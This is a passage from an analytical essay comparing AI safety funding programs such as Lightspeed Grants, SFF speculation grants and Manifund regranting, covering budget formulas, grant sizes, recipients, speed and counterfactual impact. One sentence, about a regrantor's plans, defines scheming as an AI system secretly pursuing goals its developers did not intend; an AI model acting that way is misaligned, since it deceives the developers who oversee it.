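The second case was common in 2023. The main MATS program had received $885,000 in speculation grants before Lightspeed recommended $297,818 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $48,000. It kept the $885,000 and received nothing more from the two recommendations. SFF's published table lists about $3.7 million in speculation grants, about $1.7 million of which exceeded what the rounds recommended from the same donor. The evaluators didn't necessarily think this excess was wasted. The Centre for Long-Term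 Resilience, a British think tank that accounts for about $0.5 million of it, also received $769,000 from another funder in the SFF round. Still, quick decisions by individuals could matter more to a project's funding than the long evaluation that followed.

### How a round grades its venture grantors

Lightspeed planned to adjust venture grantors' budgets after the round, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does. The launch post gives no formula, but *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* does. That document dates from February 2025, so the details may have been different in 2023.

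The evaluators' curves first give each grant a value. The most valuable dollar in the round counts as 1, and every other dollar counts as 1 or less. Tallinn then decides how much money to put back into grantors' budgets in total, and SFF divides it in proportion to the value of their grants:

new budget = old budget − grant + (value of the grant × total put back ÷ total value of all the grants).

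In SFF's example, a grantor called Alice has $200,000 and gives away $50,000. Her grant is valued at $33,000, and Tallinn puts back three times the total value of all the grants. Alice gets $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000. If Tallinn had put back only the total value, her budget would have been $183,000. Her new budget therefore depends as much on how much Tallinn puts back as on her judgment. At three times the total, a grant increases her budget as long as its average dollar is worth more than a third of the round's best dollar.

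If a grantor is also an evaluator, SFF leaves out that person's own scores when it values their grants. Grantors never own their budgets, and a larger budget gives them only more influence over future grants. They can also fund projects they expect the round's evaluators to rate poorly, if they are willing to see their budgets shrink.

A commenter on an announcement by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warned that this could encourage harmful grants. Suppose a grant has a 10% chance of looking far better than every other grant in the round, but could also do enough damage to be harmful on balance. If the formula can't give a grant a negative value, Alice loses the same $50,000 whether the project achieves nothing or causes a disaster, so the small chance of a huge reward might tempt her to fund it. This is a weakness if grantors care mainly about their budgets. Concern for their reputations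 gives them a reason to avoid such grants, since SFF warns that a badly rated grant can hurt both the grantor and the recipient.

### What Lightspeed changed

Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) both ran rounds in mid-2023 that drew many of the same applicants. Lightspeed's evaluators recommended a total of $9.62 million, and SFF's recommended $9.16 million. The *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) shows how the two programs' plans differed.

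| | Lightspeed Grants | SFF, second half of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants invited | individuals, nonprofits, projects without a charitable sponsor | charities and, for the first time, companies |
| Deadline | July 6 | June 27 |
| Fast decisions | within 14 days | most by July 25, for requests made by June 20 |
| Main timetable | answers around the start of August | money by the end of September |
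| Evaluators | about five | six |
| Shared projects | evaluators split the cost equally | evaluators take turns |

To avoid giving the same applicants too much, SFF waited for Lightspeed's amounts and took them into account when it set its own. This let Tallinn run two competing processes without paying twice for the same need. For example, Lightspeed recommended $472,577 for FAR AI, and SFF recommended a further $404,000.

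The last row of the table matters more than it seems to. In SFF's version, the software has the evaluators take turns giving a little money to the project where they think the next dollar would do the most good. With A and B's original preferences, both methods produce the same grants. Now suppose B wants to give Z $50,000 first, then fund X up to $60,000, and then a fourth project, W. A still wants to fund X up to $60,000 and then Y.

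| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal refunds (Lightspeed) | $60,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Taking turns (SFF) | $60,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 |

When the evaluators take turns, A has already given X $50,000 by the time B gets to it, so A ends up paying $55,000 of the $60,000 and B pays only $5,000. With Lightspeed's refunds, each pays $30,000. Taking turns lets B pay less by ranking a shared project lower, while Lightspeed splits the cost equally as long as B's money reaches X at all. In this respect, Lightspeed's method protected better against donor chicken.

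### Evaluators and regrantors

Unlike a regrantor, a Lightspeed evaluator couldn't decide alone who got money, how much, or when. In the first example, A's favorite project was X, but most of A's money went to Y because B also liked X. An evaluator couldn't know in advance how much money they would have or which projects it would fund.

Evaluators also worked from a pool of applications. When Habryka asked readers to spread the word, he said the program could only be as good as the grants that applied to it. Regrantors can find someone who hasn't thought of applying, as Becker and Araujo did with their China scholarships. But a regrantor may look at one appealing proposal without asking what else the money could do, while an evaluator has to compare it with the rest of the pool to draw up curves.

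Donors had more power at Lightspeed than at Manifund, because they could still withdraw after reading the evaluators' reasoning. But the public saw less than at Manifund. Lightspeed shared applications with its staff, collaborators, evaluators and funders, who could publish evaluations, but it did not require a public explanation for every grant.

Venture grantors were most like regrantors because they could fund a project quickly on their own judgment, though a group of evaluators would later grade their choices.

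## What did the two programs fund?

Lightspeed Grants seems never to have published a list of its grants. The amounts are public only because Tallinn asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to include them in the results of an SFF round. SFF's table lists 95 Lightspeed awards totaling $9,623,415, with a mean of $101,299 and a median of $54,900. The largest, $493,000, went to Orthogonal, a group working on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, and the two smallest were $1,000 each.

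Some of that money was never paid out, because four recipients had received speculation grants that replaced their awards from the second of Lightspeed's two funding batches. The four were Orthogonal, the main MATS program, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. Orthogonal kept its $438,000 from the first batch and also received a $275,000 speculation grant, while the other three received nothing from Lightspeed itself. The replaced awards total about $451,000. Excluding them leaves about $9.17 million for 92 recipients and lowers the median slightly, to about $53,700.

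The number of separate recipients is a little lower still, because three rows are for teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which together got $405,000, and three are for projects by someone called Van Nostrand.

### One request in six

Lightspeed received about 600 requests totaling about $150 million, or $350 million counting the maximum each applicant asked for. Roughly 16% of the requests received some funding, and the awards came to about 6% of the money requested. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of its applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or half of those that passed its quick first screening.

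Weak applications don't fully explain Lightspeed's lower rate. Habryka found $15–20 million in requests that he would have funded by the standards of earlier SFF and LTFF rounds, and he guessed that he would have found another $5–10 million with more time. Lightspeed therefore had enough money for between a third and two thirds of what he thought worth funding. Other evaluators also shaped the final list, so it won't match his picks exactly. Even so, a rejection from Lightspeed in 2023 was weak evidence that a project was bad.

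The first tranche gave $5,669,156 to 68 recipients, which is 11% of the requests. Of the remaining $3.95 million, a little under half went to 27 recipients who had received nothing in the first tranche, and the rest topped up 51 of the original 68. In a later forum discussion, *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, Habryka recalled that extra money had led Lightspeed to reverse some rejections. Many of the 27 were probably among those initially rejected. One of the 27, listed as "Carey AI Safety Research", received $191,000.

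Lightspeed Grants invited requests of $5,000 and up, but five of its awards were smaller, including $2,200 for a podcast on AI risk and $3,000 for an AI safety group in Aachen. These were probably partial awards to projects where an evaluator thought the first part of the funding would be much more valuable than the rest.

### The missing announcement

The public doesn't know what most of these grants were for. In 68 of the 95 rows, which account for $4.68 million, both the receiving charity and the purpose are listed as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". The other 27 rows name the organization but list only general support as the purpose, so no row describes a specific piece of work.

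The announcement doesn't seem to have appeared. In August 2026, three years after the round, the launch post still had no link to one, and SFF's table still had the placeholders. The table's 68 rows do have short titles, and some are clear enough, such as "Newberry Bostrom Assistant Hire" ($59,200). Others, such as "Haddad Automating Experts" ($186,700) and "Freestyle Research" ($96,000), don't explain what the grant was for. Nobody outside the program can check whether these recipients did what they promised, because their plans aren't public. Manifund, by contrast, has a public page for every project.

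### Manifund's 331 regrants

By mid-2026, Manifund counted 331 regrants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects, for a total of $5.1 million, or about $15,400 per regrant and $25,400 per project. The dashboard itemizes only the 146 regrants of the 2025 cycle, which total $1.98 million, with a mean of $13,600 and a median of $6,500. These last three figures are approximate because the dashboard rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars.

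These figures understate how much each recipient got, because the dashboard counts each contribution separately, even when one regrantor pays the same project several times. AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, got its $97,000 in seven installments from four people. Lightspeed merged its evaluators' shares into a single award, so it's fairer to compare its awards with the total each Manifund project received. The 146 regrants went to 88 projects, with a mean of about $22,500 and a median of about $7,500 per project.

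Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen made many of the tiny regrants. Kidd made 38 regrants and Chen made 30, nearly half of the cycle's regrants but only about 15% of the money. The other 12 regrantors on the dashboard averaged about $21,500 per regrant. Neel Nanda gave $450,000, more than a fifth of all the money, including a single grant of $200,000.

Eight projects received 56% of the money:

| Project | What it does | Amount | Regrantors |
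|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | research on the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research | early-stage AI safety research group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Lighthaven venue | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research | helps technical people around the world publish AI safety research | $115,000 | 4 |
| Feature film | a cautionary tale about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
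| AI Digest | interactive explainers and demonstrations | $97,000 | 4 |
| Acausal research | how AI systems might reason about agents they can't communicate with | $80,000 | 3 |
| Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship | support for new writers on AI | $70,000 | 2 |

Lightcone, the third-largest recipient, ran Lightspeed Grants. Marius Hobbhahn gave it $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, and wrote that this wasn't the kind of grant he had wanted to make. He had meant to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He may not have found enough of them, or he may have decided that Lightcone was a better use of the money.

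Lightspeed spread its money more evenly than Manifund. Its eight largest awards made up 32% of its total, although its typical award was about seven times the typical amount a Manifund project received.

Manifund's money was concentrated in 2023 as well. According to Manifund's review of that year, 54 projects received $2.01 million, including about $95,000 from ordinary donors rather than regrantors. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $400,000 to a set of alignment projects led by the researcher Ethan Perez, mostly for computing power. He paid half at first and the other half two months later, after seeing progress. Apollo Research got $335,000 from three regrantors, according to Manifund's 2026 appeal, and Timaeus got $143,000. Together, the three received about 44% of the year's money. By contrast, Joel Becker and Renan Araujo gave only $1,500 each for an explainer about China's national cybersecurity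 emergency center.

### Individuals and organizations

Both lists can be sorted roughly by type of recipient. An entry counts as an individual or one-off project if its title includes a person's surname or describes a single piece of work, such as a survey, film or trip. An entry counts as a group if it appears to be an ongoing organization, program or lab.

By this rule, individuals and one-off projects received 57 of Lightspeed's 95 awards and 43% of its money. The median award to a named person was about $51,000, close to the US doctoral stipend that Adam Gleave had used as a benchmark for his regrant. Some awards listed under a surname may have funded organizations, however. "Campos Safer AI Project" ($325,800) appears to have funded the organization SaferAI, and reclassifying it would cut the individuals' share of the money to 39%.

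The other 38 awards went to groups. SFF's table doesn't give founding dates, so the groups can't all be reliably divided into new and established ones. Some were clearly new, such as Apollo, which launched in May 2023 and received $277,169, and Timaeus, which was just getting started and received $29,400. Others were well established by the standards of the field, such as the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Together these received about $615,000. The LTFF, itself a fund, received $197,659 of that, which it would divide into small grants.

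Many Manifund project descriptions include how far along the work is, which allows a three-way split. The table counts a group as new if it seems to be starting up (for instance, if it asks for seed money) and as established if it wants money to continue or extend existing work.

| Recipient, 2025 cycle | Projects | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals and one-off projects | 59 | 38% |
| New groups | 12 | 13% |
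| Established organizations | 17 | 49% |

A few of these judgments are debatable, but most of those involve small amounts. More than half of the new groups' money went to Lyptus. The rest went to groups such as the AI Governance Exchange, which got $12,000 in seed funding for work on China and AI safety, and Safe AI Germany, which got $5,000.

Manifund gave about half of its 2025 money to organizations that already existed, although two thirds of the projects it backed were individuals or one-off efforts. This doesn't match the usual picture of regrantors mostly discovering unknown people, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the purpose of regranting, since an established organization can still be short of money.

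A foundation with a median grant in the hundreds of thousands of dollars is unlikely to process many requests as small as the smallest regrants. Kidd made all eight of the cycle's regrants for travel and conference presentations, totaling about $10,500. They included $500 for emergency travel to a conference in New York, $502 to bring a researcher from China to a conference on AI control, and $900 for a student to present interpretability work at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

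### Research, policy, people and media

The next comparison assigns each award to one kind of work, based on the award's title or, if it went to an organization, the organization's main activity. "Research" covers technical work on AI systems, including theory and software tools for researchers. "Policy and strategy" includes law, advocacy and research on how society should handle advanced AI. "Field-building" means training, events, community organizations and support for other people's careers or giving. "Media" covers journalism, films and explainers for a wider audience.

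| Kind of work | Lightspeed | Manifund, 2025 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 42% | 35% |
| Policy and strategy | 20% | 21% |
| Field-building | 20% | 23% |
| Media | 2% | 18% |
| Other or unclear | 16% | 3% |

The percentages are shares of the money. The Lightspeed column is less reliable because many grants have no listed purpose, and some organizations do several kinds of work. Palisade Research, for example, counts as research, but much of its work demonstrates AI risks to policymakers. Moving its $401,627 would shift four percentage points from research to policy.

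The two programs gave similar shares of their money to policy, but Lightspeed divided its share among 14 recipients, while most of Manifund's went to one. Forethought received $365,000 of Manifund's $407,000 in policy grants, and counting it as research would reduce Manifund's policy share to about 2%. Manifund's other policy grants were mostly small, such as $10,000 for a campaign to build support for an AI treaty between the United States and China. Lightspeed gave $404,200 for a project on AI safety litigation, $302,900 to the Legal Priorities Project and $226,500 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It also gave about $139,000 to three campaigns to pause or ban the development of advanced AI, including PauseAI.

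Manifund's regrantors put a much larger share of their money into media, spending about $361,000 in the 2025 cycle compared with Lightspeed's $208,000 from a pool nearly five times as large. Almost all of Lightspeed's media money went to two awards for AI Safety Info, a website that answers questions about AI risk. The regrantors funded a less conventional mix: a stage musical about AI safety ($10,000), a TikTok channel intended to reach ten million people ($11,000), a documentary called *Making God* ($10,000), and the feature film in the table of large grants.

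Gavin Leech gave $97,000 of the film's $100,000. He wrote that its makers produced some of the only AI art he admired, and that their methods cost less than a tenth as much as traditional film production. Chen gave the other $3,000, partly because of the director's earlier work with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Manifund had funded media before on a smaller scale. Becker and Evan Hubinger gave ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, $37,000 in 2023 and 2024, according to Richardson.

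Technical research's share of Manifund's funding seems to have fallen. In 2023, projects labeled as technical AI safety received $1.57 million, about three quarters of the money Manifund sent out that year. Projects labeled as AI governance received $112,000. The labels are Manifund's own, and a project could have more than one, so these figures can't be compared exactly with those for 2025. Still, a fall from about three quarters in 2023 to about a third in 2025 is probably too large to be due only to labeling. Part of the fall comes from the disappearance of a few huge research grants, such as the one for Perez's projects.

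Both programs also funded work outside AI. Lightspeed gave $60,000 for work on vegan nutrition, $30,000 for a study of war strategy and $72,000 to Lantern Bioworks, the tooth decay startup that Manifund's regrantors also backed. In 2023, the biosecurity specialist Gavriel Kleinwaks spent $41,700 of her Manifund budget on a proposal to the UK government about detecting pathogens and disinfecting air with ultraviolet light. Four regrantors together gave $1,150 to test whether orexin, a brain chemical involved in wakefulness, could reduce people's need for sleep, and Chen gave $400 to a campaign against killing male chicks. Manifund's grants outside AI were mostly small, and everything outside its four main categories came to about $56,000 in the 2025 cycle.

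### How small were the grants?

In its announcement, Manifund (2025) describes regrantors as seeding early projects with $5,000 to $50,000 and says that good regrants are often "local, small & fast". Sorting both programs' grants by size shows how well this describes them.

| Amount received | Lightspeed awards | Share of money | Manifund projects, 2025 | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 10 | under 1% | 46 | 7% |
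| $10,000 to under $50,000 | 32 | 8% | 32 | 32% |
| $50,000 to under $100,000 | 24 | 18% | 5 | 17% |
| $100,000 or more | 29 | 73% | 5 | 44% |

Almost nine in ten Manifund projects got less than $50,000, and about half got less than $10,000. But the ten projects that got $50,000 or more together received 61% of the money.

When each regrantor's contribution is counted separately, 57% of the money went out in regrants of less than $50,000, which is a more flattering figure. It measures how much each regrantor was willing to risk at a time, while the earlier figure, also correct, measures what recipients had to work with. Forethought, for example, received one grant of $200,000, one of $100,000, and the other $65,000 in grants of $50,000 or less.

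More than half of Lightspeed's awards were for $50,000 or more, so they weren't small by Manifund's definition. Less than 9% of the money went to smaller awards. Even though 69% of awards were under $100,000, they accounted for only 27% of the money, and most of the rest went to a few dozen larger awards.

Lightspeed's median award was more than twice the LTFF's median for 2022 but only about a quarter of SFF's. Manifund's median project received $7,500, much less than the typical LTFF grant. Its mean of $22,500 was also below the LTFF's, which was about $37,000 between January 2022 and April 2023.

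Even the programs' biggest awards were small compared with Tallinn's largest donations elsewhere. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) reports that his giving funded $44 million in grants in 2023, and a reader's list of his ten largest donations ranges from $909,000 to $2.8 million. Lightspeed's largest award was a little over half the size of the smallest donation on that list, and all 146 regrants in Manifund's 2025 cycle totaled less than the largest donation on it.

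## How quickly did applicants get an answer and the money?

Funders measure speed in different ways. Lightspeed Grants promised a decision within a set number of days of an application, while Manifund often quotes the time from a decision to a bank transfer. An applicant may care more about the total time from having an idea to receiving the first dollar, including the time spent finding someone to ask. Someone with rent to pay may care most about getting an answer on the promised date, even if that date is two months away.

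Lightspeed's decisions came roughly two weeks later than it first promised. Manifund can pay within a week of a regrantor's decision, but it doesn't seem to have published figures on how long applicants wait for that decision.

### Lightspeed's summer

| Date in 2023 | Event or plan | Days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| about June 6 | applications open | −30 |
| July 6 | applications close | 0 |
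| July 20 | last promised date for venture answers | 14 |
| July 29 | email moves final decisions to about August 14 | 23 |
| around August 1 | original date for final decisions | about 26 |
| August 14 | new date for final decisions | 39 |
| end of August | planned payment | about 56 |

The promised wait ranged from 30 to 60 days because everyone had to wait for the same round to finish, so a person who applied on the first day would wait a month longer than one who applied at the deadline. The new date increased the wait to about 69 days for the early applicant and 39 for the late one. Payment would take another two and a half weeks.

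The 200 or so people who had asked for a fast venture grant were told in the July email that the time for those grants had passed and that any money would now come from the full round. Habryka later recalled that everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get a venture grant. Both accounts can be true if the email only followed up on an earlier rejection, but its wording suggests that some applicants were still hoping for one of these grants. He remembered the full round's decisions going out on time or perhaps a week or two late, after "a small hiccup". He didn't mention the bank transfers, so the end of August is only the planned payment date.

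When Lightspeed Grants launched, one commenter thought the name implied an answer in about 24 hours and suggested "Quite Fast Grants" instead. Another wrote afterwards that decisions had taken much longer than expected but were still pretty quick, and that Lightspeed had kept people informed far better than the LTFF. This commenter judged funders more by how late they were than by the total wait, because uncertainty hurts applicants most. By that standard, a funder that reliably answers in 60 days is better than one that promises an answer in 30 but may not meet the deadline.

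The same commenter thought the S-Process was an odd choice for a program meant to be fast, because one missing input can hold up the whole calculation. Habryka replied that the process came with venture grants, which he called by far the fastest way he knew to make grants. That is a good defense of venture grants, but most applicants funded in Lightspeed's own round had to wait for the evaluators to finish.

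At least one applicant, who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria, heard nothing for months and eventually asked in public whether the silence meant a rejection. Habryka checked and found that an email sent on August 8 had bounced. Each applicant also had a link to check their application's status, which was meant to spare them this kind of guessing.

The first tranche used up roughly the $5 million Habryka had announced, and the 27 recipients who appear only in the second had probably been rejected before more money came in. They waited longer for a yes than the timeline above suggests, and anyone who had taken another job in the meantime may have had less use for the money. Habryka had written under the launch post that he was still approaching funders, so a careful reader could have guessed that a rejection might not be final. Lightspeed could have avoided these reversals by waiting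 for the full budget, but that would have delayed the 68 recipients in the first tranche.

### Manifund's claims

When Manifund launched regranting in 2023, it expected most regrants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and recipient. By 2025 it was promising less than a week, "when needed", from a regrantor's recommendation to money in the recipient's bank account. This doesn't prove that the program sped up, because the 2023 estimate also included the time between conversation and recommendation. Manifund's current home page advertises grants "in days instead of weeks" without specifying the starting point.

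These claims all leave out the time it takes to interest a regrantor. Chen admitted at the launch that regrantors, a few weeks after receiving their budgets, were making grants more slowly than he had expected. He hoped publicity would bring them more applications.

Even after a regrantor approves a grant, the project receives the money only if pledges reach its minimum funding level. Otherwise, the pledges go back to the donors. In July 2023 the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch backed Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher studying the inner workings of neural networks. Bloom's project reached its minimum some weeks later, when another donor, Dylan Mavrides, added $25,000 of his own money.

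### What the dates show

Manifund publishes a lot about each grant, but its records make it hard to measure how quickly applicants got an answer and the money. Its dashboard gives only the month of each regrant and no payment dates, and project pages show only approximate ages for old comments, such as "over 2 years ago". The nine cases below are those where other information helps date the grant.

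| Project | What is known about the timing | Regrants |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, first grant | applied through the open call that began in July 2023 | August 2023 |
| Joseph Bloom | needed a second donor to reach the minimum | July 2023 |
| Robert Long, AI consciousness research | his regrantor had urged him toward the work earlier in 2023 | October 2023 |
| Timaeus, later request | a regrantor's comment and Manifund's approval both date from 2024 | 2024 |
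| Poster at a Tokyo AI safety conference | marked "urgent" | April 2025 |
| Apart Research | existing funding ended in June 2025 | June 2025 |
| Travel to a New York conference | marked "emergency" | October 2025 |
| Poster at a machine learning workshop | marked "retroactive" | November 2025 |
| Travel to AAAI 2026, an AI conference | closed on January 18, 2026 | none |

The first Timaeus grant took less than two months from application to regrant, and probably about one, since regrantors had already committed $112,000 by the program's fourth week. The team's proposal on Manifund mentions similar requests to Lightspeed and SFF. Lightspeed planned to announce its decisions in mid-August, so Manifund was at most a few weeks faster.

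This sample is small, and eight of its nine projects received regrants. The exception is Manifund's *Travel support for career transitioner to attend AAAI 2026 (with accepted paper)*, which requested $1,500 and had raised nothing a week before closing. The dashboard shows no regrant to it. Applicants in this position may never get an explicit answer, though they at least know from the closing date when to stop waiting. They are also common. About 150 projects posted proposals in 2023, and only 54 projects received money that year, including some that regrantors had sought out. At least 64% of the open proposals therefore got nothing in 2023, and a median waiting time for funded projects would exclude them all.

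The Manifund dashboard better shows how long a project waits for the rest of its money after the first regrant. In the 2025 cycle, 30 projects received more than one regrant, and 21 of them got all of theirs within a single calendar month. The other nine waited longer. AI Digest, for example, received $25,000 in June 2025, $20,000 in July, another $20,000 in October and $32,000 in December. Waiting is a problem for a team that has to hire someone, because it can't do much with a quarter of the salary. Some of the later regrants may have met new needs, though, so these gaps may not all be delays.

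### Other funders

The Long-Term Future Fund reported a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023, which was respectable given that applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. However, the fund rejected about a quarter of applications at a quick first screening. If the median includes those rejections, and they all went out within 29 days, only about a third of the applications that got a full review had an answer by then.

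The median response time doesn't include the wait for payment. The fund had recommended $13.0 million in grants over the period and paid out $12.16 million. One approved grant still unpaid at the time of the report was a one-year, $220,000 stipend for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner. The period covered by the median also ends just before the fund ran short of money in the summer of 2023. The fund doesn't seem to have published a newer figure, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide to funders, describes the fund as in transition.

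The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has changed the most, at least by its own account. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker investigating it. Staff spent the spring of 2026 removing steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above the bar. They approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after first speaking with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. An unknown researcher asking for $10,000 may wait much longer, and Coefficient Giving gives no median wait. It also describes staff time as the main limit on its work, as Cotra did in 2023.

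| Funder | From | To | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed, full round | deadline | decision | 39 days | revised plan |
| Lightspeed, venture grants | application | answer | 14 days | promise |
| Manifund, 2023 | first conversation | end of the process | under 2 weeks | expectation |
| Manifund, 2025 | recommendation | money in the bank | under 1 week | claim for urgent cases |
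| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | application | response | 29 days | median |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | first conversation | approval | 12 days | single example |

Only the LTFF's figure describes what happened to a typical applicant. The others are plans, promises or a showcased example, so the table can't be used as a ranking. It suggests that regranting's speed advantage has narrowed since 2023, at least for projects that a large funder is already keen on. Regranting also faces more competition in making small, quick grants. In 2026 Chen himself recommended two other funders for their speed: Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Rapid Grants program of BlueDot, an AI safety training organization.

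### When a few weeks matter

Habryka's case for speed was mostly about small projects. He argued that if every application brings weeks or months of uncertainty, it becomes hard to run a low-budget experiment or follow up on a test that went well.

In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, the philosopher Robert Long asked for five weeks' pay to draft a research strategy and do more empirical work. Under Lightspeed's revised timetable, even someone who applied on the last day would have waited longer for a decision than the project would take. Joel Becker, the regrantor, estimated that media requests, job hunting and funding applications were taking up a bit less than half of Long's time. He priced those hours at $60 each, rounded up, and gave $7,200 to free them for research. Becker doubted that Long needed the money in the usual sense, but he wanted the research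 to come first. He thought podcasts could wait because Long would be at least as interesting a guest in a year.

Even so, the idea took a long time to become a grant. Becker had been nudging Long toward this work since earlier in 2023, after hearing him hesitate to ask an AI company for a desk and access to its models. The regrant came in October, so even if the final paperwork was quick, it shortened the whole process only slightly.

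The benefit of speed is easiest to see when applicants face a deadline. A travel grant that arrives after the conference can repay someone who went anyway, as the retroactive poster grant did, but it can't help anyone get there. Apart Research called its request urgent because its money would run out in June 2025, and all of its regrants came that month. It might have lost staff if they had come a few weeks later.

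In the 2025 cycle, nine funded projects had titles or summaries that showed they were urgent: Apart, two requests for bridge funding, and six for travel or upcoming conferences. Together they received about $293,000, or 15% of the total. Other projects may have been urgent too. Manifund considers computing power, travel and hiring exceptional people good uses of fast funding, and thinks slower funders with more money are better suited to an organization's yearly planning.

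For larger projects, getting enough money can matter more than getting some of it quickly. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* asked for $670,000 in 2024 for four projects over eight months. It raised $80,680 on Manifund, about 12% of the target. Partly because of the shortfall, Timaeus first focused on one of the four, and it never carried out another as planned.

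Bloom needed his next grant to arrive before the last one ran out. In an update on Manifund, he wrote that his first line of research had gone more slowly than he had hoped and that he had switched to a more promising technique with his funders' agreement. By then, Lightspeed had awarded him another six months of funding, so he could expect to continue for most of the year. He probably wasn't much affected by whether Lightspeed took 39 days or 69 to decide, because he still had Manifund money to pay for the work.

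## Did they find projects that larger funders had missed?

Several of Manifund's early recipients have become well known in AI safety. That alone doesn't show that larger funders had missed them, because a regrantor can back a good project that other funders are about to back.

A regrant can make a difference in three ways. It can come before other funding and save the project time. For example, if SFF would have funded a project two months later anyway, the regrant saved it two months. It can be the only money available, so that without it the project would shrink or never happen. Or it can draw in other funders who would not otherwise have given.

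| Project | Regrants | Came first? | Only money available? | Drew in others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200, August 2023 | yes, for research | no | possibly |
| Robert Long | $7,200, October 2023 | no | unclear | small donors on the site |
| ChinaTalk | about $37,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | yes | apparently, at the time | unclear |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | yes, narrowly | no | unclear |
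| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | unclear | no | probably, $25,000 |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | no | no | no sign of it |
| Survey of AI safety research | $9,000, 2024 | yes, for that edition | no | yes, at least $5,000 |

Manifund used seven of these in its 2026 fundraising appeal, and Richardson picked the eighth, Gavin Leech's survey, as a favorite, so regranting should look its best in these cases.

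### Ahead by weeks or months

Timaeus is the strongest example of regrantors funding a project early. The team reported no other funding in its original Manifund proposal, and Hoogland later called the regrants its first money for research. Hubinger, who gave most of it, had mentored him. Marcus Abramovitch wrote on Manifund that he wasn't equipped to judge the mathematics, but he thought highly of the people and gave $10,000 to take the project past a $125,000 threshold.

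Other funders recommended grants to Timaeus soon after the regrants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that, in the same half-year, its own round recommended $426,000 for Timaeus and Lightspeed recommended $29,400. These total about $455,000, which is probably the sum that Abramovitch and Richardson round up to $500,000. If SFF paid by the end of September as planned, the regrants came only a month or two earlier. Lightspeed would have been a poor substitute for the regrants, since it gave Timaeus nothing in its first tranche.

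Some of Tallinn's money also went to closely related work. Lightspeed awarded $50,900 to an entry called "Carroll Developmental Interpretability". An SFF speculation grantor gave $20,000 to the organizers of a summit on singular learning theory, apparently the one Hoogland's team had run that summer. When Abramovitch heard about the large SFF grant, he ruled out giving Timaeus more for the time being.

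SFF's 2026 round recommended at least $513,000 for Timaeus. That year, its leaders joined researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to found Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving backed the merged group with $160 million, and Manifund uses that figure to calculate a 53-fold return on its regrants. Manifund helped Timaeus start sooner, but SFF would very likely have funded it anyway.

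Neuronpedia's head start was probably shorter. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had built a website where players tried to explain what individual neurons in a language model respond to. At launch it had no revenue, and Lin was paying for it himself. Chen gave him $2,500 as a retroactive reward for a working site. Chen commented on Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* that he trusted his judgment of web apps but had little idea whether this one would help AI safety. Another donor, Anton Makiievskyi, enjoyed the game but couldn't see the use of naming neurons.

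Soon afterwards, Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the LTFF, approved $25,000 for Lin to cover three months. Chen's grant was a tenth of that size, and someone else was probably already considering the larger one when Chen made it. By February 2024 Lin was paying the bills again, and he kept paying them until the LTFF funded him.

By then Lin had dropped the game and, working with Joseph Bloom, had turned Neuronpedia into a reference tool for interpretability researchers. Manifund reports that DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's infrastructure. Chen has called this one of his most prescient grants. He was right to back Lin, though the game he funded no longer exists.

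### Funders who knew and held back

ChinaTalk comes closest to being a project that nobody else would fund. In 2023 Jordan Schneider ran the newsletter and podcast part time on about $35,000 a year from subscriptions and occasional advertising. He asked Manifund's regrantors for $150,000, including $85,000 for a full-time researcher on AI safety in China.

Joel Becker was a longtime listener, but the lack of other funders made him suspicious. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*, he distinguished two kinds of possible explanation. Some would also be good reasons for him not to fund the project, such as Schneider knowing less than he seemed to. Others would apply only to other funders, such as a foundation's minimum grant size or its nervousness about China.

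Then Becker called Schneider, who said that Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, was very enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider grants that small. This is secondhand, but it fits Cotra's account of a foundation with too few staff. Schneider hadn't mentioned the endorsement in his proposal. Becker would have put it in the first few lines, and he took the omission as a sign that Schneider was bad at writing proposals rather than good at manipulating people.

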